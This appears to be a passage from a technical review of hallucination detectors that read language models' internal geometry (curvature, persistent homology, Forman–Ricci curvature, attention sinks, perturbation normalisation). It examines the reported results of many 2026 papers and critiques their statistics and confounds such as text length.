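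*The Digital Dunning-Kruger Effect* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "confused" hallucinations, where the internal states are unstable, from "stubborn" ones, where the states settle at too early a layer. The stubborn ones sound like the repeated errors that sampling methods miss. The paper's detector, GHOST, feeds geometric features and output probabilities into one nonlinear classifier. On four datasets, it outperformed other methods that use a model's internals. Its overall accuracy doesn't show how much the geometry contributed, because the output probabilities are useful on their own.

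### Methods that do measure curvature

Shamsi (2026), in *Density Ridge Selective Prediction for LLM and VLM Hallucination Detection*, follows the last layer from token to token and uses a genuine curvature formula:

κ = |v₂ − v₁| / [(|v₁| + |v₂|)/2]²

The right-angled path has a curvature of 1.41 and the evenly spaced straight path has a curvature of 0. But the formula also depends on changes in step length, so a straight path with steps of length 1 and 3 has a curvature of 0.5. Doubling every distance halves the curvature, so a path with longer steps can look less curved even if its shape is the same.

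Besides mean and peak curvature, Shamsi measures the straightness of the path, its mean and peak step lengths, and the position of the sharpest curvature. Shamsi places the right answers in the six-dimensional space of these features and finds the line along which they are most densely packed. An answer far from that line counts as suspect.

The reported AUROCs are remarkably high, from 0.93 to 1.00 across seven pairings of a model and a question set, some with images. But each test had only 60 questions, and the results table reports different versions of the method for different pairings. Choosing the best of many versions on so few questions can raise the scores considerably. Shamsi also kept only questions that produced several correct answers, which excludes those that a model nearly always gets wrong.

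For Mistral-7B on a set of factual questions, mean curvature alone scored 0.892, below the 0.913 for the probability that the model assigned to its answer. The full ridge method scored 0.971, so its gain over probability came from combining the features or from the labelled examples used to fit the ridge.

*Geometry of Divergence* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures the turning angle itself, but across the turns of a conversation. The researchers recorded one hidden state per turn while models solved maths and coding problems or handled airline and retail requests. In all six pairings of task and model, the hidden states reversed direction more in failed attempts than in successful ones. The average cosine of the turning angle was 0.03 to 0.15 lower in failed attempts, on a scale from −1 to 1.

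Failed attempts also tend to last longer, and Liang and colleagues warn that length alone makes a path more curved. They take one state per turn to reduce this problem, but their main comparison averages over whole attempts, which still differ in length. A failed airline request may also involve a wrong tool call or a missed instruction, so the result is more about task failure in general than about confabulation.

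### Swapping hidden states between right and wrong answers

All of these results are correlations, so a feature could accompany wrong answers without helping to cause them. For example, a hard question might produce both an unusual path and an error. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) tries to test for causation by changing hidden states and watching what the model writes next.

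Akarlar ran 61 prompts through Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model with 28 layers, and sampled 20 continuations of each. A prompt counted as forking if it produced at least two right continuations and two wrong ones, and 27 did. Asked to complete a sentence about the capital of Myanmar, the model wrote Naypyidaw, the right answer, three times and Yangon 17 times. This is confabulation in Farquhar's sense. Comparing continuations of the same prompt removes differences in topic and difficulty. About half of the forking prompts contain a false premise, such as "Since the Amazon River flows through Europe", so a right continuation has to correct the prompt.

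The right and wrong paths start from the same hidden state and usually separate after the model writes its first token. They must separate once the two texts differ, because a hidden state depends on the text so far. "Naypyidaw" and "Yangon" would have different hidden states even in sentences where both were correct.

The swaps are more informative. Akarlar copied the hidden state at one layer, just after the first token, from one continuation into another continuation of the same prompt, then let the model continue. Each figure comes from 24 trials, three on each of eight prompts.

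- Inserting a state from a wrong continuation turned a right one wrong in 87.5% of trials at the most effective layer, and in 68.5% on average across layers.
- Inserting a state from a right continuation turned a wrong one right in 33.3% of trials at the most effective layer, and in 16.0% on average.

Akarlar concludes that wrong answers behave like a basin that is easy to fall into and hard to leave. The evidence for this asymmetry is weak, because the controls only test whether wrong answers become right. Inserting a state from a different prompt gave a right answer 12.5% of the time. Sampling again gave one 10.4% of the time, so nearly 90% of fresh samples were not right. If any disturbance made the model start afresh, most right continuations would go wrong whatever state Akarlar inserted. A fair control would be to insert a state from another right continuation and count how often the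 answer goes wrong.

The main figures also vary within the paper. At layer 20, a single swap after the first token corrected the answer in 33.3%, 29.2%, 20.8% or 12.5% of trials, depending on the table or graph. The corruption rate at that layer was 87.5% in one run and 58.3% in another run of the same swap. Akarlar calls the comparisons of layers exploratory because the study tested 28 of them without correcting for the number of tests.

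Even with better controls, the swaps could not show that spread or curvature causes errors. A swapped state carries the content of the other answer, so a state from the Yangon continuation may steer the model because it represents Yangon. To test whether geometry causes errors, an experimenter would have to change how far the states spread or how sharply they turn while keeping their content the same.

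Another of Akarlar's experiments shows why a correlation with hallucination is not enough to establish a cause. A direction in the hidden states identified hallucinations with about 80% accuracy, but removing it while the model wrote did not prevent them. The signal reappeared in later layers within two or three steps.

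## What do persistent homology and curvature find in attention maps?

Two sets of points can have the same spread even if one forms a ring and the other forms two separate clumps. Persistent homology records such differences in how points are connected. Most of the hallucination detectors that use it work on attention maps instead of hidden states. Another detector, which uses the curvature of a graph, also starts from attention maps.

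### Persistent homology

If four points lie on a line at 0, 1, 3 and 7, and we join any two whose distance is at most some threshold, a threshold of 0 leaves four separate pieces. As the threshold rises, the points at 0 and 1 merge at a distance of 1, the point at 3 joins them at 2, and the point at 7 joins at 4. Persistent homology records each piece as a bar that starts at 0 and ends at the distance where the piece merges with another, so the bars here have lengths 1, 2 and 4. One more bar never ends, because one piece always remains, and most methods leave it out.

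The method also records loops. At a distance of 1, the corners of a unit square join along its sides and enclose a hole. At 1.41, the diagonally opposite corners join too. Under the usual rule, a triangle is filled in once its three corners are joined, so the hole disappears and the loop's bar runs from 1 to 1.41. The full collection of bars is the barcode.

In the first example, the lengths of the bars for pieces add up to 7. This is the length of the minimal spanning tree, the same shortest network that the persistent homology dimension is based on.

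### TOHA: how strongly an answer is tied to its prompt

To apply this to an attention map, researchers treat each token as a point and set the distance between two tokens to 1 minus the attention weight between them. Two tokens with a weight of 0.9 are 0.1 apart, and two with a weight of 0.05 are 0.95 apart.

TOHA, a detector built on such graphs, comes from *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, which Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in July 2026. They designed it for models that answer from a supplied text, and they expected the tokens of a faithful answer to have strong links to the prompt. The method works as follows:

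1. Run the model over the prompt and answer, and turn one head's attention map into a graph.
2. Set every distance between two prompt tokens to zero, so that the whole prompt counts as one piece.
3. Add up the lengths of the bars for pieces and divide by the number of answer tokens. The result is the head's divergence.
4. Repeat this for every head on about 100 answers already labelled as faithful or hallucinated, and rank the heads by how much higher their average divergence is for the hallucinated answers.
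5. Keep the top heads, up to ten, choosing the number that gives the best AUROC on the labelled answers.
6. Score a new answer by its average divergence over those heads.

Bazarova and colleagues prove that the sum in step 3 is the total length of the shortest set of links (a forest) that connects every answer token to the prompt, directly or through other answer tokens.

Suppose an answer has two tokens. The first token's largest attention weight on a prompt token is 0.7, so its distance from the prompt is 0.3. The second token's largest weight on a prompt token is 0.2, and its weight on the first answer token is 0.6, so its distance is 0.8 from the prompt and 0.4 from the first token. The shortest forest uses the links of 0.3 and 0.4, and the divergence is (0.3 + 0.4)/2 = 0.35. If the second token's weight on the first were only 0.1, the distance between them would be 0.9. The shortest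 forest would then link the second token directly to the prompt, and the divergence would rise to (0.3 + 0.8)/2 = 0.55.

A one-token answer has a single link, so its score is 1 minus its strongest attention to the prompt. Bazarova and colleagues found that detection got worse on one-word answers but stayed above chance.

The experiments covered five open models with 7 billion to 13 billion parameters. The table gives AUROCs for Mistral-7B. The three methods that need extra samples used 20 per answer. SelfCheckGPT uses an entailment model to compare an answer with the other samples.

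| Task | TOHA | SelfCheckGPT | Semantic entropy | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO (long answers from passages) | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| CNN/DM and recent news (summaries) | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| XSum (one-sentence summaries) | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| CoQA (conversation about a passage) | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| SQuAD (questions on a passage) | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

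TOHA scored higher than SelfCheckGPT in 13 of the 21 pairings of model and task, lower in 7 and the same in one. It needs only one answer and took about a seventh as long as SelfCheckGPT did with a single extra sample.

The high scores on CoQA and SQuAD come from an easy test. Bazarova and colleagues labelled an answer faithful only if it matched the reference exactly, and hallucinated only if it shared few words with the reference, did not contain it, and was confirmed wrong by GPT-4o. They dropped all other answers. A SQuAD reference is a phrase taken from the passage, so the faithful answers were largely copied phrases, which should be easy to recognise in the attention map of a head that copies text. On MS MARCO and the news summaries, where people had marked the errors, TOHA's AUROC ranged from 0.56 to 0.76.

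Many of the heads that TOHA selects are copying heads, which attend to what followed an earlier occurrence of the current text. Finding them requires no labelled hallucinations, so Bazarova and colleagues also tried a version that averages the four strongest copying heads. With Llama-2-7B, this version scored 0.89 on CoQA and 0.62 on MS MARCO, close to the labelled version's 0.90 and 0.65. With Mistral-7B, it scored about 0.1 lower than the labelled version on both datasets.

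The labelled version works well with few labels. With Llama-2-13B and 100 labelled answers, a linear probe scored 0.65 on CoQA and 0.78 on SQuAD, while TOHA scored 0.92 and 0.88. A probe must fit thousands of weights to those 100 answers, whereas TOHA only ranks heads. The chosen heads also transferred fairly well to other data. For Mistral-7B, choosing them on a different dataset made no significant difference to the scores on either set of summaries.

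Ignoring the links within the prompt is essential. When the score was the length of the shortest network over the whole graph, including those links, AUROC on MS MARCO fell below 0.4 with both Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B.

### Links to the first token

Attention heads often put much of their weight on an attention sink, a token that carries little meaning and is usually the marker at the start of the text. This marker is part of the prompt, so TOHA treats a strong link to it like a strong link to the passage. An answer token that puts 0.8 of its attention on the marker and almost none on the passage is only 0.2 away from the prompt, so it looks well grounded.

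Bazarova and colleagues observe that in the selected heads, hallucinated answers often attend strongly to the first token. That alone would lower their divergence, but the method works only if their divergence is higher. It could still be higher if a copying head puts nearly all its weight on a matching word when there is one, and somewhat less weight on the first token when there isn't.

In *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026) argue that TOHA depends partly on sinks, because the shortest forest is likely to run through them. A token's sink score is the average attention it receives from later tokens, and they trained a classifier on these scores alone. On seven datasets with four models, the classifier usually beat other attention methods, including TOHA's divergence. However, five of the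 datasets consist of questions without a supplied passage, a setting TOHA was not built for.

Attention sinks also can't explain all of TOHA's success. Bazarova and colleagues trained two classifiers on all of Mistral-7B's heads, one using attention to the first token and the other using divergence. The attention classifier scored 0.65 on MS MARCO and 0.61 on CoQA, while the divergence classifier scored 0.86 and 0.98.

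### The same divergence on computer code

Generated code allows a stricter test because an experimenter can run it to see whether it works. In *CodeTD*, Voronkova, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) count a program as a hallucination if it fails its functional tests. They compute the prompt–answer divergence for every head, for loops as well as pieces, and train an XGBoost classifier on these divergences and the average self-attention. No programming problem appears in both the training and the test data.

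With DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, Voronkova and colleagues' method reached an AUROC of 0.864 on HumanEval, 0.812 on MBPP and 0.692 on the harder BigCodeBench. The best alternative attention method scored 0.817, 0.776 and 0.676. Classifiers using only prompt or program length scored between 0.50 and 0.59, so length alone explains little of the result. Performance dropped when they trained on one benchmark and tested on another, but their features still transferred better than the alternatives in 80% of cases.

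They also used the classifier to choose among several programs written for the same problem, and the chosen programs passed their tests significantly more often than randomly chosen ones. Problem difficulty can't explain this, because it is the same for all the candidates. So the attention maps contain some information about the particular answer. But a program must satisfy a detailed specification in the prompt, which makes this task closer to following a supplied text than to recalling a fact.

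### HalluZig: loops that last from layer to layer

TOHA examines each head separately, while *HalluZig* (Samaga, Gonzalez Arroyo and Dey, 2026) tracks how the whole network of attention changes from layer to layer. Samaga et al. suggest that true statements produce loops of attention that last for many layers, and that hallucinations produce many short-lived ones.

1. At each layer, average the attention maps of all heads and keep the strongest 10% of the weights as links. This gives one graph per layer.
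2. Between each pair of neighbouring layers, insert a graph that contains the links of both. The sequence then alternately adds links and removes them, which is why the method is called zigzag persistence.
3. Record each loop as a bar from the layer where it appears to the layer where it vanishes, and discard bars shorter than five layers.
4. Turn the bars into a fixed list of numbers. The most successful version is the persistence image, a 32 × 32 heat map of when loops begin and end.
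5. Train a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on labelled examples.

The triangles in these graphs are never filled in, so any three mutually linked tokens count as a loop. If all three links are present from layer 3 to layer 8 and one disappears at layer 9, the loop begins at layer 3 and ends at layer 9.

The table gives AUROCs for the persistence image. FAVA is the set of annotated passages that Sriramanan and colleagues used. The other two question sets have no supplied passages. NQ-Open contains Google searches, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. Samaga and colleagues report the best run in their main tables and the average of five runs in an appendix.

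| Test | Best run | Average run | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAVA, Llama-2-7B | 0.821 | 0.787 | 0.723 |
| FAVA, Llama-3-8B | 0.826 | 0.789 | 0.682 |
| NQ-Open, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.730 | 0.683 | 0.748 |
| NQ-Open, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.712 | 0.673 | 0.694 |
| TruthfulQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.733 | 0.659 | 0.589 |
| TruthfulQA, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.641 | 0.621 | 0.581 |

Averaged across runs, HalluZig beats the baselines on FAVA and TruthfulQA but not on NQ-Open. The FAVA comparison is also uneven, because HalluZig was trained on labelled passages and the baseline, the attention score, needs no training. Samaga and colleagues copied the attention score's results from the original paper, which used a different selection of passages, and their own accuracy figures imply a test set of only 92 passages. On summaries from RAGTruth, HalluZig scored 0.734, compared with 0.542 for the attention score.

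Length could explain part of these results. The number of loops in a graph is the number of links, minus the number of tokens, plus the number of separate pieces. Because the method keeps 10% of the possible links, the length of a text determines both the number of tokens and the number of links. A text of 300 tokens has 44,850 possible links, so it keeps 4,485 and has at least 4,186 loops, whatever the attention pattern. A text of 600 tokens has at least 17,371. The five-layer rule then removes some loops, but longer texts start with far more of them. Longer summaries are also more likely to contain an error, and the RAGTruth test counts a summary as hallucinated if it contains even one. Samaga and colleagues did not compare HalluZig with a detector based on length.

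They did test whether following loops across layers adds anything, and a version that computed ordinary persistent homology at each layer separately had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed errors and false alarms) about 13 points lower. Lasting loops may also be related to correctness outside attention-based detection. *Learning Global Hypothesis Space for Enhancing Synergistic Reasoning Chain* (2026) reports that the persistence of loops alone predicted correct reasoning with an AUROC of 0.74, ranging from 0.70 to 0.78 across eight benchmarks.

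Samaga and colleagues tested transfer between models by training HalluZig on Vicuna-7B's attention and applying it to Llama-3-8B's, then doing the reverse. HalluZig beat the attention score by 3 points in one direction and 7 in the other. Both models processed FAVA passages that other models had written, so the shared pattern may come from the passages more than from any process of hallucination in the models.

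HalluZig reached over 98% of its final F1 score using the first 70% of the layers, which would save some computation. Long texts still require a lot of computation because their graphs contain so many links. Averaging the heads reduces it, but may hide the few copying heads that TOHA relies on.

### Forman–Ricci curvature

Each link in a graph has its own curvature. In the simplest form of Forman–Ricci curvature, this is 4 minus the sum of the degrees of the two tokens the link connects, where a token's degree is its number of links. A link between two tokens of degree 2 has curvature 0, and a link between tokens of degree 10 and degree 2 has curvature −8. Forman–Ricci curvature is popular partly because it takes little compute. *Neural Feature Geometry Evolves as Discrete Ricci Flow* (2025) contrasts it with Ollivier–Ricci curvature, which requires solving an optimisation problem for every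 link.

The simple formula can give a strongly negative score to a link that isn't a bottleneck, meaning one that information from many places has to pass through. Researchers often interpret such scores as signs of bottlenecks anyway. If ten tokens are all linked to one another, each has degree 9 and every link scores −14, even though information has many routes around any one link. A common extension adds 3 for every triangle that contains the link, which raises each score here to 10.

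Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs*, applied a weighted version to attention maps. Multiplied out, their formula for a link between tokens u and v is

F(u,v) = w_u + w_v − √w_uv × (Σ w_v/√w_vy + Σ w_u/√w_uz)

Here w_uv is the attention weight on the link between tokens u and v, and w_u and w_v are the total weights of the links at u and v. The first sum covers v's other neighbours y, and the second covers u's other neighbours z.

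Jalilifard and colleagues computed the average curvature of each attention head in the last five layers, for four models' answers to NQ-Open questions. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, wrong answers had lower curvature than right ones in most heads. In Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B, this was true of most heads only in the last layer. They conclude that wrong answers involve bottlenecks, where context from earlier tokens gets lost.

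The formula gives two reasons to doubt this. First, it has no term for triangles, so a link that is the only route between two tokens can have the same curvature as one with many alternatives. Second, curvature falls as a text gets longer. If u and v each have 10 links of weight 0.1, the curvature of the link between them is 2 − √0.1 × (9/√0.1 + 9/√0.1) = −16. With 20 links of weight 0.05 each, it is −36. In an attention map, a token usually gives at least a little weight to every earlier token, so a longer answer has more links and lower curvature. The comparison did not adjust for length, so if wrong answers were longer than right ones, length alone could produce the reported difference.

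Jalilifard and colleagues themselves avoid curvature in their detector, partly because it depends on length and is slow to compute. They use two cheaper features of each head:

- Outgoingness is w_u + w_v, the curvature without its negative part. They take its 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles over all links.
- Attention entropy measures how evenly the head distributes its attention.

A linear probe trained on these features and labelled answers had an average AUROC of 0.80 across 16 combinations of model, question set and temperature. A trained probe on the eigenvalues of the attention graph averaged 0.78, and EigenScore averaged 0.77. The first probe beat both in 13 of the 16 combinations.

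The comparison casts some doubt on HalluZig's TruthfulQA result. The eigenvalue probe scored 0.81 and 0.78 there with Llama-3.1-8B at the two temperatures, but Samaga and colleagues got only 0.589 from the same method and model. They attribute their low score mainly to unbalanced labels, with only 91 answers in the smaller of the two main classes.

Outgoingness also has a simple form. A token's attention weights, including its weight on itself, always add up to 1, so under the paper's definition w_u is 1 minus u's self-attention. Two tokens with self-attention of 0.2 and 0.5 have an outgoingness of 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3. The detector therefore mostly measures self-attention, as the attention score in LLM-Check does, but it uses a trained probe to weight each head.

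That training matters because the direction of the effect depends on the model. For wrong answers, most heads had higher self-attention in Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B but lower self-attention in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. A fixed rule that flagged high self-attention would therefore work on only some models.

### Neglected text and false recall

Attention maps are a natural place to look for evidence that a model is ignoring the passage it should be summarising. They may not reveal errors about facts learned in training. Samaga and colleagues acknowledge that the feed-forward parts of the layers are known to store factual knowledge, and that their method cannot detect an error that arises only there.

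The results fit this expectation only loosely. HalluZig averaged about 0.79 on FAVA passages and between 0.62 and 0.68 on questions answered from memory. But the detector from Jalilifard and colleagues reached about 0.80 on questions that also had to be answered from memory. Attention maps evidently differ between right and wrong answers even when there is no passage to neglect. The difference might come from the kind of question, the model's uncertainty or the form of the answer. Jalilifard and colleagues say their method cannot distinguish poor use of context from missing knowledge or from attention sinks.

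A better test would compare the detector's accuracy on one model's answers to the same questions with and without a passage. It would also repeat each question several times to identify which wrong answers change. None of these studies sorted wrong answers this way, so their scores don't show how well the detectors catch confabulation in particular. TruthfulQA is an especially poor guide because many of its wrong answers are popular misconceptions that a model could have learned in training and would repeat.

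### Persistent homology of hidden states

Researchers have also computed barcodes from hidden states, but mostly for large collections of prompts. In *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary inputs with inputs in which an attacker had hidden extra instructions. They grouped the prompts' last-token hidden states into clouds of 4,096 points and reduced each cloud's barcode to at most 41 numbers. Clouds of attacked prompts had fewer loops, and their points merged at greater distances on average.

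A simple classifier perfectly distinguished the two kinds of cloud in Mistral 7B. Each cloud contained thousands of prompts, though, and many small differences can add up to an obvious one. The clouds also shared many prompts, since Fay and colleagues drew 64 clouds of each kind from about 62,000 prompts. Linear classifiers could already separate individual prompts almost perfectly in the middle and upper layers. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) uses the same kind of barcode summary to follow a model through training, again with many prompts per cloud, in this case 250.

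*TIPS* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to judging a single case. It treats the tokens of one question as the point cloud and computes seven numbers from its barcode, such as the average distance at which pieces merge and the persistence of the longest loop. A classifier trained on these numbers predicts whether the question is ill-posed, for example because it is ambiguous or lacks a date. Its F1 score averaged 0.786 over eight models, compared with 0.755 for the best alternative. For sorting questions into nine categories, the scores were 0.394 and 0.366.

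An ill-posed question may well lead a model to invent something, but this score depends only on the question, so it would be the same for a right answer and a wrong one. Applying the method to the answer's tokens instead would be difficult for short answers, because a loop needs at least four points and many trivia answers have fewer than four tokens.

A more basic problem may be that persistent homology is poorly suited to detecting how right and wrong answers differ. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) compared paired right and wrong examples in three models of about 7 billion parameters and found that the hidden states of the two groups differed mainly in their average position. Removing this one direction of difference reduced detection to chance. A linear probe can detect such a shift, but a barcode depends only on the distances between points, so it stays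 the same when they all shift together. For example, moving points at 0, 1, 3 and 7 to 100, 101, 103 and 107 leaves the barcode unchanged.

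## Which kinds of error do geometric scores respond to?

Most tests so far sort answers only into right and wrong. But a wrong answer often has other faults, such as straying from the question, contradicting itself or using unusual words, and any of these could raise a geometric score. To find out which fault raises the score, an experimenter has to vary one at a time.

### Changing one fault at a time

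Yeats and colleagues did this with template sentences. They collected 550 questions with numerical answers: 400 multiplications of numbers between 40 and 59, 70 questions about the year of a historical event, and 80 questions about how often a word appears in a list. Each reply quotes the question and then gives the number, as in "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438." They altered the replies in five ways:

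- **Correctness:** They shifted the number. The largest errors were 100 to 999 in arithmetic, 21 to 50 years in history and 3 in counting.
- **Confidence:** They put "probably", "maybe" or "not" before the number.
- **Relevance:** They paired the reply with a different question, in the strongest version one from another subject.
- **Coherence:** They repeated the reply up to four times, with a wrong number each time except the last.
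- **Completeness:** They ended the reply early, after as little as 70% of it.

They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the texts and computed the hidden score, matrix entropy and the attention score. The table gives AUROCs for the strongest version of each change. The pooled rows combine 225 questions from the three subjects.

| Change to the reply | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
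| Wrong number, arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Wrong number, history | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Wrong number, counting | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Wrong number, pooled | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Irrelevant, pooled | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Incoherent, pooled | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Cut short, pooled | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| "Not" inserted, pooled | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

The hidden score detected large arithmetic errors well, and its AUROC was still 0.88 when the number was off by less than ten. In counting, its AUROC was 0.53, which is no evidence of a signal, because chance alone typically shifts an AUROC by about 0.05 with 80 right and 80 wrong replies, and Yeats and colleagues also reported the best of 32 layers.

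More surprisingly, the hidden score separated irrelevant replies from normal ones far better than it separated false replies from true ones, even though the irrelevant replies were true. For example, a reply that correctly multiplies 46 by 53 is true but irrelevant to a question about a battle.

It did so best at the first of the 32 layers, where the model has barely begun to process the text, so the cause may be simple repetition. A normal reply quotes the question in the prompt. The repeated words have similar hidden states, which produce small eigenvalues and a low hidden score. An irrelevant reply quotes a different question, so it repeats fewer words and the score rises.

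Repetition would also explain the scores of the incoherent replies. Four near-copies of a sentence add many eigenvalues close to zero, which pull down the average logarithm, so the hidden score ranks these replies as the safest. Matrix entropy gives tiny eigenvalues almost no weight and tends to rise as a text gets longer, so its perfect result may reflect the extra length of the incoherent replies. For the shortened replies, the hidden score rises and matrix entropy falls, which fits this explanation. A control that repeated the correct number four times would have separated the effect of contradiction from that of repetition, but Yeats and colleagues did not include one.

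The row for "not" is also hard to interpret. The paper describes the change as lower confidence, but "The answer is not 2438" flatly denies a true statement, so it tests falsity more than doubt.

### Why pooling the subjects hides the signal

The hidden score separated right from wrong replies fairly well in arithmetic and history, but poorly when Yeats and colleagues mixed the subjects. Each subject has its own typical range of scores, and scores differ more between subjects than between right and wrong replies within a subject.

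In the extreme case, the ranges do not overlap at all. A wrong reply from a high-scoring subject then always outranks a right reply from a low-scoring one, and a wrong reply from the low-scoring subject never outranks a right reply from the high-scoring one. Comparisons across subjects therefore average 0.5, whatever the detector does within each subject. With three subjects of equal size, a third of the comparisons are within a subject and two thirds are across subjects. For the hidden score this gives

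pooled AUROC = (1/3) × (0.92 + 0.69 + 0.53)/3 + (2/3) × 0.5 = 0.57

Yeats and colleagues measured exactly this figure. The match is partly luck, because the single-subject figures come from different layers, but it suggests that the three ranges hardly overlapped. Under these conditions, even a detector that was perfect within each subject would have a pooled AUROC of only 0.67.

Pooling degraded the attention score a little less. Yeats and colleagues suggest this is because attention weights always add up to 1, which keeps them on a similar scale in every subject. The lengths of hidden states are not constrained in this way.

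### Comparing an answer with altered copies of itself

Their remedy is to judge each reply against slightly different versions of the same reply, a method they call perturbation normalisation:

1. Find the number in the reply.
2. Make six copies in which the number is changed by −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 or 5.
3. Compute the geometric score for the original and for each copy.
4. Subtract the copies' average score from the original's score, and divide by the copies' standard deviation.

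Suppose a reply has a score of 4.0, and its copies average 4.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The normalised score is (4.0 − 4.6)/0.2 = −3, so the reply stands out from its copies. A wrong reply is usually one wrong number among several, so its normalised score should be near or above zero. The subject's typical range cancels out because the copies share it.

On the smallest errors, with the subjects pooled, the AUROC of the hidden score rose from 0.56 to 0.96. Matrix entropy also reached 0.96, and the attention score reached 0.89.

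This is the best evidence in the study that the scores contain information about correctness. The copies have the same question and wording as the original and are almost the same length, so none of these can explain the result. Probability might explain it, however, because the model often assigns the highest probability to the right number. An obvious test would be to compare the probabilities of the seven numbers directly, but Yeats and colleagues do not report this comparison.

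The copies of a wrong reply may also include the right answer, and in counting, where the smallest error is 1, they always do. The method then resembles a multiple-choice test with seven options, which a model can do well on even if it would have given a wrong answer unprompted.

It is unclear how the method would work outside this dataset. Every number has obvious neighbours, but to check a singer's name, someone would have to choose other plausible singers. Each copy also requires another pass through the model.

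A more serious limitation is that the researchers planted the errors. If a model confabulates a date because it assigns several dates about equal probability, its wrong answer might stand out from the copies just as much as the right one would. Yeats and colleagues also used the test questions to choose the best layer, so 0.96 is probably somewhat too high even for planted errors.

### Sorting errors by their cause

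Another approach is to classify hallucinations by how they arise. Korun (2026), in *From Prerequisites to Predictions*, tested a taxonomy with three types, each of which should leave its tokens in a different position relative to clusters of embeddings:

- **Centre drift:** The prompt gives the model little to go on, so its output drifts towards the middle of the space.
- **Wrong well:** The prompt is ambiguous, and the model settles in the wrong cluster.
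- **Coverage gap:** The prompt combines ideas that the model never met in training, so its output is far from every cluster.

Korun wrote 15 prompts for each type. One drift prompt was just "The". A wrong-well prompt began "The bank announced record levels of", and a coverage-gap prompt began "The xenoplasmic refractometry of late-Holocene". GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, continued each prompt for up to 60 tokens, and Korun repeated the experiment 20 times.

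Only coverage gaps had a recognisable signature. Their last-layer hidden states were the closest to the origin in 19 of the 20 runs. But the difference was small, with an average distance of 237 compared with 246 for drift and 244 for wrong wells, and it was statistically significant in at most four runs. No measure reliably separated drift from wrong wells. When Korun used preset thresholds to assign tokens to the three types, only 18.5% of the tokens matched the intended type, and nearly half matched none.

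Korun acknowledges that even the coverage-gap result may reflect the rare or invented words in those prompts. No one checked whether the continuations were false. In one printed example, GPT-2 continued the sentence about the bank with "deposits", which is a sensible reading of the prompt rather than an error.

The experiment is more informative about statistics. Fifteen prompts with 60-token continuations produce 900 tokens, but these are not 900 independent observations, because tokens from the same continuation resemble one another. For one measure, a test that treated the tokens as independent found a significant difference in 80% of runs, while a test that used one average per prompt found one in 5%.

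The choice of prompts can also mislead. In a follow-up, *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types*, Korun (2026) rescaled the hidden states so that they varied equally in every direction. An entropy measure separated drift from coverage gaps in 13 of 20 runs with the original 15 prompts per type, but in only one run with 30 prompts per type. A different measure, similarity to the nearest cluster, separated wrong wells from coverage gaps in eight runs and from drift in three. Korun expects clearer differences in larger models, but these experiments do not test that.

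### Errors that resemble correct recall

Coverage-gap prompts are an extreme case, and most users ask about real people and events. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* examines wrong answers from Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to questions about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. It divides these errors by whether the model had drawn on something it had learned about the person.

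For example, a model may have learned to associate Barack Obama with Chicago. That association can lead to the correct statement that he studied there or the false statement that he was born there. By contrast, a model that has learned nothing about someone called Brenda Johnston may simply name a city.

To tell the two kinds apart, the researchers blocked attention to the person's name and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as associated, meaning that it depended on what the model had learned about the person. They classed the remaining errors as unassociated.

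The table gives AUROCs for distinguishing each kind of error from correct answers with Llama-3-8B. The probe used the last token's hidden state.

| Detector | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Trained probe | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views for the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views contain no information about the model's hidden states or its answer, yet they detected unassociated errors about as well as the answer's probability did. A detector could therefore do well in this test just by identifying obscure people. The probe did better than page views on both kinds of error, so it used information beyond a person's obscurity. With Mistral-7B, the probe scored 0.92 on unassociated errors and 0.63 on associated ones.

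At layer 25 of Llama-3-8B, the hidden states for correct answers and for associated errors had spread apart equally, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 within each group (1 would mean that they all pointed the same way). Those for unassociated errors stayed closer together, at about 0.5. The researchers attribute this higher similarity to the shared wording of the question, which dominates because little information about the person reaches the last token.

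They also computed the silhouette coefficient, which compares each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group. It is near 1 for well-separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. It was 0.40 between correct answers and unassociated errors, and 0.00 between correct answers and associated errors.

So in this test, the errors that were easiest to detect formed a tighter cloud than correct answers did, which is another case in which wrong answers do not simply spread out. Yin and colleagues found a higher intrinsic dimension for wrong answers, but the two results do not strictly contradict each other, because a small cloud can still have many dimensions.

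The groups were bound to differ in attention because the researchers sorted errors by how much the model relied on attention to the name. The difference in agreement among repeated answers was not guaranteed in the same way, and it matters more for confabulation. Unassociated errors tended to change when the researchers asked again, which brings them close to confabulation in Farquhar's sense. Associated errors were more consistent, so a detector that misses them may still detect confabulation well.

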